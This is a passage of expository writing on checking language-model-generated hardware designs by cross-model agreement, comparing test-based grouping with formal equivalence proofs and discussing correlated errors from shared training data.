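An older way to find agreement is to simulate all the designs on tests written by a language model and group those with matching outputs. Alvanaki and colleagues did this with the same designs, varying only which model wrote the tests. When all four models agreed, precision was 43% with tests by Claude and 84% with tests by Gemini or GPT-OSS. In one task, an encoder for data transmission, four wrong designs were grouped with sixteen correct ones because their outputs matched on all of Claude's tests.

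Formal agreement removes this dependence on the tests. Its lead over the best tests is less certain, because 18 correct out of 19 is consistent with a true precision from 75% to 99%. It also gives no answer for 73% of the tasks. Some of those tasks may have several valid designs with different delays, which a strict check puts in separate groups.

A proof that four designs are equivalent doesn't show that any of them is correct. Alvanaki and colleagues argue that independently trained models have different weaknesses and are unlikely to make the same mistake. But the models learn from much of the same material. Ghorab and colleagues note that public textbooks, code repositories and teaching sites are among the most common sources of training data. Models may also learn from one another's output, and all of them work from the same ambiguous description.

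An engineer might ask for a ten-state counter, wanting it to run from 1 to 10. Textbook counters usually run from 0 to 9, so all four models may well write it that way, and the checker will correctly prove their designs equivalent. Adding more models trained on the same textbooks would not help much. When the models disagree, a counterexample between two groups gives the engineer an input for which the description needs to be clearer.
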